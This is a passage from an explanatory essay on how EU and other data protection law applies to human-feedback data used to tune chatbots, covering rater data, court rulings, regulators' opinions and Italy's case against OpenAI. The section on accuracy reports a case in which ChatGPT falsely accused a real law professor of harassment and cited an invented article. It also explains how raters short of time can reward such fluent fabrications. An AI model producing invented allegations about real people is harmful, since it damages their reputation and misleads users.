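Companies had people listening to voice assistant recordings well before they had people reading chatbot conversations. Smith recalls reports from around 2019. Apple's contractors regularly heard highly sensitive recordings from Siri users, thousands of Amazon workers reviewed Alexa clips, and Microsoft's contractors heard children whose Xbox microphones had switched on by accident. Facebook paid contractors to transcribe users' audio chats without telling the contractors where the recordings came from. Facebook said the users had opted in to transcription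 and that it had paused the work.

Companies now disclose more about human review in advance. Meta tells Quest headset users that trained reviewers may process their voice recordings if they allow storage for product improvement, and Google asks Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A warning like that gives people a choice, but it is hard to comply with when asking about their own illness.

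### The raters' own data

A reviewed conversation also records the reviewer's work, as it did at OpenAI for InstructGPT. Google's reviewers judge whether Gemini's replies are inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, then suggest better ones, so Google receives both their judgments and their writing. Those suggestions serve the same purpose as the example answers that InstructGPT's contractors wrote.

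Linking each rating to its rater can help the developer spot someone who approves everything or has misunderstood the instructions. The same link lets an employer judge how fast someone works and how often they disagree with colleagues. Anthropic's and Google's promises to users about separating feedback from an account don't cover the person paid to read the chat.

The Outlier worker told Nieman Lab that most of her projects averaged $17 to $20 an hour, and that much of the work came in 30-minute blocks. She called the income "incredibly helpful" and liked being able to log in whenever she had time. One freelancer's experience can't show what raters typically earn, especially in countries with much lower wages.

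Hourly pay also doesn't show what the work involves. Her chats were often about subjects like literature, mathematics and health, while Meta's contractors came across explicit photos. Removing the senders' names would have protected the senders, but the contractors would still have had to look at the photos.

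## What data protection law requires, and what regulators have found

The GDPR applies to rated conversations, and to the models trained on them, only where they contain personal data, which the conversations usually do. A company that stores a chat under a user's account knows whose it is, and a chat without the account name may contain the user's name, employer or diagnosis. It is less clear whether a rating is personal data, and authorities disagree about whether a trained model can be.

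### When a rating is personal data

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the institute that set it for his personal data. The institute refused to release his exam script. The EU Court of Justice ruled in *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. Opinions, like facts, are personal data if they relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect. The court added that the comments were also information about the examiner.

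A rater is in the same position as the examiner in Nowak. The rating records what the rater thought, so it is the rater's personal data as long as somebody can identify the rater. Usually nobody is in the position of Nowak, the exam candidate, because a model wrote the text. But Stiennon and colleagues' raters also judged summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and those ratings are the writers' personal data too if anyone can identify the writers.

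Developers often replace raters' names with codes. The Court of Justice ruled on coded opinions in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that handles failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the board could match to names. The court held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, but that coded data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has a realistic way to identify the people behind the codes. The board could identify the commenters, so it should have told them that Deloitte might receive their comments.

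The same reasoning applies to a data-labelling company that sends coded ratings to an AI developer. The labelling company knows its raters, so it holds personal data and has to tell them who will receive their ratings. The developer may be able to treat the same file as anonymous, but that is harder to argue if the file also contains survey answers that could identify raters, as PRISM's might. The case is simpler when a logged-in user presses thumbs-up, because the chatbot company itself can link the rating to the account.

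### When a model is personal data

If a trained model contains no personal data, a developer can satisfy an erasure request by deleting the stored records. Otherwise, the request may also apply to the model.

A language model splits text into tokens and stores numerical relationships between them. In a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), Hamburg's data protection authority argued that neither the tokens nor the relationships contain information about a particular person. On this view, people's rights cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model itself. The authority also concluded that unlawful training would not by itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

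Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected any general rule of that kind in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anybody could extract the data from the model directly or that a user could obtain them through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment has to consider every means that the developer or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, and the developer needs documents to support a claim of anonymity.

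*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models as Personal Data* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) argues that a model which has memorised personal data is itself personal data, and that people can therefore demand access, correction and erasure in the model as well as in the training files.

The Hamburg authority's argument from tokens is too broad, because it would also make a compressed file of medical records anonymous. Such a file consists of numbers that mean nothing on their own, but ordinary software can restore the text. The authority's better argument is that some extraction attacks take unusual access and effort, and methods that nobody is reasonably likely to use do not count under the law. This supports testing each model, as the EDPB requires. However, EDPB opinions do not bind courts. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) described a different EDPB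 opinion as soft law and an authoritative guide to interpretation. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the question of anonymity.

Under the EDPB's test, the tuning method can affect whether a model counts as anonymous. In Pappu and colleagues' experiments, much less of the rated text ended up in the policy when it was tuned with a reward model than when it was tuned with a direct preference method. A developer that uses a separate reward model therefore has a better argument that its policy is anonymous with respect to the rated text. The policy may still contain personal data from pretraining, so anonymity with respect to the rated text would not make the whole model anonymous.

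A reward model outputs only a score, so a user can extract little from it. But it was trained directly on the rated text, and the test also covers anyone who could obtain the model's files, so a developer would need evidence from attacks on those files too. A reward model built for one identified user is much easier to classify. It relates to that person in content, because it describes their preferences, and in purpose, because the company uses it to decide what to show them.

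### Finding a legal basis

A controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. OpenAI had mentioned both its contract with users and its legitimate interests, and later explained that the contract was its basis for providing ChatGPT, not for training. In April 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, told the company to stop relying on the contract for training and to choose either consent or legitimate interests. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, according to *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which the Garante later fined the company.

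To rely on legitimate interests, a company must have a lawful and specific interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people concerned. That weighing includes what those people reasonably expect, how sensitive the data are, and what protection the company offers. The EDPB accepts that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI models.

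The software engineer with Parkinson's disease opted out of training and then pressed thumbs-up. When a company relies on legitimate interests to process personal data, Article 21 lets people object on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If the opt-out counts as such an objection, it is hard to see how a later click could cancel it when the user did not know it would.

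The company could argue instead that a user consents by clicking the rating button. Consent under the GDPR has to be specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A clear notice beside the button might be enough. Without one, the company can infer from a thumbs-up only that the user liked the answer. No regulator has ruled on this, but treating every rating as permission to train on the whole conversation looks open to legal challenge.

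Neither argument helps with the engineer's manager, who appears in the chat but has not agreed to anything. For people like that, the company has to rely on legitimate interests, and it usually has no way to tell them they can object.

An employer or client can normally justify recording which paid rater gave which rating, because it has to pay raters and check their work. Consent would be a weak legal basis, since someone who needs the job cannot easily refuse. A contract to rate answers does not obviously cover using those ratings to study the rater's political views.

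### New purposes, and no more data than necessary

Companies often collect conversations for one purpose and want to use them for another. *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* (2024), a consultation by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a bank that supplies customer data to a developer for tuning a model. If the bank collected the data directly from its customers, it has to tell them about the AI training.

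The bank must do more than tell customers about the new use. Unless they consent or a law allows it, Article 6(4) requires the new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The bank has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the likely consequences and any safeguards. If a customer contacts the bank about a blocked card, using the chat to improve the bank's own card-support assistant is close to the original purpose, while letting the developer use it in a general model for other clients is much further from it.

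When a chatbot keeps learning from its users, the original purpose of using their data is harder to separate from later ones. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warns that repeated retraining on feedback "may blur the boundaries between initial purposes and subsequent optimisation". The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and the draft interprets its data protection treaty, Convention 108+. The draft also includes A/B testing among the secondary uses for which users may lack adequate information or control.

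A company must also use no more personal data than its purpose requires. OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it could not exclude all personal information from training, because models need it to learn how language works and to understand prompts. It described stricter measures for fine-tuning, which included using Microsoft's Azure Cognitive Services to remove personal information and instructing outside contractors who categorised data to leave out entries that contained any.

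That difference is reasonable, because a developer can look over a fine-tuning dataset much more closely than a large part of the web. A rated chat about improving a résumé can teach a model much the same lesson with an invented name and employer. The EDPS's *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) suggests checking which kinds of data are useful before full training, then using a representative sample and replacing identifying details. (The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS, oversees the EU's own institutions, and the guidance is addressed to them.)

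In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, extra comparisons brought only very slow gains, so the prospect of further gains is a weak reason for keeping every rated chat. It still has some weight, because the experiments covered a narrower task than a chatbot handles in dozens of languages, where rare subjects may need their own examples. The GDPR also limits how long companies can keep personal data, so those that store feedback for three or five years need a reason for that period.

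### Health, politics and other sensitive data

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal, for example, somebody's health, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. The engineer could give explicit consent for the chat about Parkinson's disease, but a user who asks how to support a sister with depression cannot consent on the sister's behalf.

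In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, the Article 9 prohibition applies once the dataset contains a single sensitive item. On a literal reading, one diagnosis could bring an entire batch of chats under the prohibition.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a softer line in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users. It reasoned that the prohibition on using sensitive data about other people in those posts takes effect when the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data. This was an urgent procedure, and private chats differ from public posts because people have some chance of finding a public post that mentions them, but almost no chance of finding out what somebody typed about them to a chatbot.

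OpenAI told the Italian authority that it warns users not to put sensitive information in their prompts. The warning may reduce how much they include, but a person asking about medication can hardly avoid mentioning the illness, and the warning does not create an exception to Article 9.

Ratings can become sensitive data too. The Court of Justice ruled in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022) that data count as sensitive if a protected fact can be deduced from them. One choice between two replies about immigration reveals little, but many choices linked to the same rater can show which side that rater is on, so a developer that keeps those links could hold sensitive data.

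### False statements about real people

The International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology describes a case in which somebody asked ChatGPT about scandals involving law professors, with quotations from newspapers. ChatGPT falsely stated that a real professor had been accused of sexually harassing a student, and quoted as evidence an article that did not exist.

Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and controllers must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The EDPS notes that AI developers use "accuracy" differently, to mean how often a system gives the right answer. Developers of reward models use it to mean how often the model's scores match raters' judgments. If a reward model correctly predicts that raters will believe the false story about the professor, it is accurate in that last sense, and tuning against it makes the false story more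 likely.

Wen and colleagues found that raters short of time do make such mistakes. A rater with no time to check an allegation has good reason to prefer a fluent one, with a quotation and a newspaper's name, to a reply stating that nothing was found.

Warning users that a model makes errors helps with transparency but does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, according to the May 2024 preliminary report of the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT. The taskforce said that users are likely to take the answers as true, even if the developer meant the model to produce plausible text and not to be a source of facts. Under the Council of Europe draft, invented claims can also be personal data if they relate to an identifiable person and affect that person's rights, reputation or interests.

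Nobody has defined what counts as reasonable steps in a tuning process. Some possible steps seem inexpensive, such as telling raters to reject unsupported allegations about named people and giving them time to check the rest. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT's evaluators already included an example of such an allegation.

The EDPS recommends letting users report errors, which can work if the company asks specifically about errors. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down button is a poor substitute because the user may not know that a statement is false, and the professor is not in the conversation to rate it.

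Correction after the fact is harder. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it fixes inaccuracies where it can, for example by fine-tuning, and otherwise keeps the person's information out of the answers. Leaving the information out would greatly help the professor, who was falsely accused, but would only partly help somebody who wants ChatGPT to give their real job instead of a wrong one.

### Security and impact assessments

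On 20 March 2023, a bug in an open-source software library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The bug could also show strangers the names, email addresses and partial card details of some paying subscribers. OpenAI contacted 440 people in Italy who might have been affected. The bug exposed this data without anyone attacking the model. Article 32 requires security in proportion to the risk, which for rated chats includes securing ordinary storage and the accounts of the contractors who read them.

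If a labelling company outside the EU reads European users' chats, the GDPR's rules on international transfers usually also apply. The controller must make sure the data stays protected after the transfer, and deleting an email address from the file is not enough to do that.

Article 35 requires a controller to complete a data protection impact assessment before starting processing that is likely to carry a high risk. OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it began documenting its assessment of legitimate interests on 11 January 2023, as part of its impact assessment. It finished a first draft, which covered training on ChatGPT conversations, on 24 February, 86 days after ChatGPT's public launch on 30 November 2022.

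A timely assessment could change how a company tunes its model. A clinic that planned to use rated patient conversations could compare DPO with a private reward model, decide that synthetic conversations are enough, or drop the project. According to the Council of Europe draft, carrying out an assessment does not in itself make processing legitimate, and some processing should never start.

### Access, correction, objection and erasure

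A rater who asks for a copy of her stored ratings has a strong case after *Nowak*. A chatbot user can also ask for rated conversations, but the company may reply that it can no longer find them because it has removed the account name. According to the ICO, the company must then explain why it cannot identify the person and, where possible, demonstrate it. The user can then supply more information, such as the date of a chat and an unusual phrase from it, which might be enough for the company to find the chat if its storage allows such a search.

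In *Nowak*, the Court of Justice also said that a candidate cannot use the right to correct personal data to change wrong answers after the exam, because the script accurately records what the candidate wrote. By the same logic, a rater who later discovers that her preferred answer was false cannot have the rating changed, though she could if the software had recorded A when she pressed B.

Organisations can handle objection and erasure requests for stored records mainly by finding and deleting the records. The ICO expects them to deal with objections and correction requests within one month, or three if they need an extension. No developer will retrain a large model for every request, which leaves open what substitute would be acceptable.

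The ICO asked for evidence on whether filtering prompts and outputs was enough, and on alternatives such as machine unlearning. A filter stops a chatbot from giving out somebody's phone number but doesn't change the model. Whether that satisfies the law depends partly on whether the model is personal data. According to the EDPB's opinion, authorities can order a developer to erase an unlawfully processed dataset or, where necessary, the model itself. Erasing a model would be an extreme response to one person's request, but less so if the developer had ignored thousands of objections.

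Training with differential privacy could strengthen a developer's argument that nothing identifiable remains. It would have to cover all of a person's records with a small enough privacy budget, and no authority has yet said how small that is.

### What official texts say about human feedback

Most official texts on AI and data protection discuss training in general, but the ICO stated in a consultation that individual rights apply to data used for fine-tuning, "including data from reinforcement learning from human feedback". It warned readers not to treat the consultation as confirmation that any particular processing was lawful. Still, the statement follows from the law, since neither the GDPR nor its UK version exempts data because somebody has rated them.

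The report of the EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce lists users' feedback on the quality of answers, along with prompts and uploaded files, as material that OpenAI uses for training. The taskforce said that OpenAI should clearly tell users about this use and be able to prove that it did.

The International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology gives the fullest account of the method, in five steps from ranking replies to tuning the model. Its main criticism is that nothing guarantees the evaluators' choices are ethical, so a reward model may reproduce their biases under the guise of an objective mathematical process. Exploitative working conditions could make their judgements worse. The group argues that replacing people with an AI judge might increase the risk, because the AI evaluates ethical questions before anyone has tuned it to behave ethically.

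The group's example of poor conditions is a *Time* magazine report on OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour. The group says they created RLHF data for ChatGPT, but *Time* described them labelling toxic text to train a system that detects it, which is a different job from ranking a chatbot's replies. The concern about pay and working conditions applies to both jobs.

Isabel Barberá's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations – Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) covers human feedback as part of a model's life cycle and describes how feedback loops can return personal data to training. The EDPB commissioned and published the report, but it presents Barberá's views, not the board's. The Council of Europe draft, however, credits the EDPB for a diagram adapted from the report.

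The same draft says that privacy discussions often neglect the stages between pretraining and use, where developers can build in many safeguards. It also warns that feedback data may reintroduce privacy risks into a system, and that "silent feedback loops" weaken people's control over how long a company keeps their data and how it uses that data. A committee of the Council of Europe issued the draft on 12 May 2026. It still has a blank heading and lists one risk twice, so it should not be cited as an agreed position. Even an adopted version would explain the convention without adding to it.

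None of these texts settles whether a thumbs-up can override an earlier opt-out, or how long a developer may keep ratings linked to the people who gave them.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

The bug of March 2023 led to the best-known enforcement case. Ten days after the bug, the Italian authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions, including better information for users and a way for them to object to the use of their data for training. On 2 November 2024, it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first on generative AI under the GDPR.

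The authority found that OpenAI had:

- failed to notify it of the data breach;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training before it started;
- given people inadequate information;
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages;
- not carried out an earlier information campaign as ordered.

The finding on information came closest to addressing human ratings, though none of the findings was about them as such. In its charges, the authority objected that the vague wording about providing and improving services in OpenAI's privacy policy of March 2023 did not properly tell users that their conversations helped to train the model. In its defence, OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview, partly to collect feedback from a wide range of users, and had not expected it to become a major consumer product. That may explain why the paperwork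 was late, but a company that launches a product to collect people's feedback can foresee that it will process their data.

The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because of the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, not because of anything to do with training. Under this rule, a company whose processing affects people in several EU countries normally answers to the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as one on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Italian authority had notified its charges and more than eight months before the Italian authority imposed the fine.

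The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before that date, and it had sent the material on continuing violations to Ireland. Both sides relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which states that a change of establishment during a case raises questions "mainly" about continuing violations. The court took "mainly" to mean that these questions arise more often with continuing violations, not that completed ones are excluded. It concluded that the Italian authority should have transferred the whole case to Ireland, because the authority had not yet reached a final decision. The court also thought that jurisdiction should not depend on how an authority classifies a violation, since the merits would then have to be examined before jurisdiction was settled.

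Having decided this point, the court did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on people's chats, and it would be wrong to cite the judgment as approval. In *Establish, Then Escape*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga (2026) find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. They warn that a company could offer a product across Europe from abroad, then set up a subsidiary before any authority finishes its case, leaving an enforcement gap around the launch. In the court's view, the lead authority could still pursue the earlier conduct, so the size of the gap depends on whether it does.

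A Cross-Border Data Forum commentary on the original decision questioned the size of the fine, which was not far below the €20 million that Clearview AI had to pay over mass biometric surveillance, but it considered the underlying violations difficult to dispute.

Other European cases have focused on launches or public posts. In 2025, the Italian authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis, privacy notice and age checks, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model. After the Irish authority went to court, X agreed in 2024 to stop using certain public posts by European users to train its chatbot Grok. No published European decision appears to have depended on human feedback, so the duties described above rest on the wording of the GDPR, judgments about other kinds of data, and guidance that mentions ratings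 only briefly.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. One change would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the usual balancing test, and would give people an unconditional right to object. Another would create an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training dataset or model despite proper efforts to keep them out. A third would add to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot realistically identify the person.

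The first change would make less difference to companies than it seems, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interests. Users could benefit because they would no longer have to give reasons for objecting, and a company would find it harder to argue that a thumbs-up had reversed the objection. The exception for sensitive data would matter more, because it would ease the problem of a single diagnosis appearing in a large batch of chats. The new definition could help developers that receive coded ratings from a labelling company.

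The EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition, which they thought went beyond the Court of Justice's rulings and would weaken protection. The European Parliament and the Council had not approved the changes at that point, and a Commission proposal does not change anyone's duties until they do.

### Outside Europe

Other countries have dealt with some of the same questions, occasionally more directly. California amended its privacy law in 2024 to state that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is closer to the EDPB's view than to Hamburg's. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' pictures, which set a precedent for orders that cover the model as well as the data. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since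 August 2023, require developers to write clear labelling rules, train labellers and check samples of their work for accuracy. These rules mostly concern label quality and do little to settle what rights labellers have over the records of their own choices.
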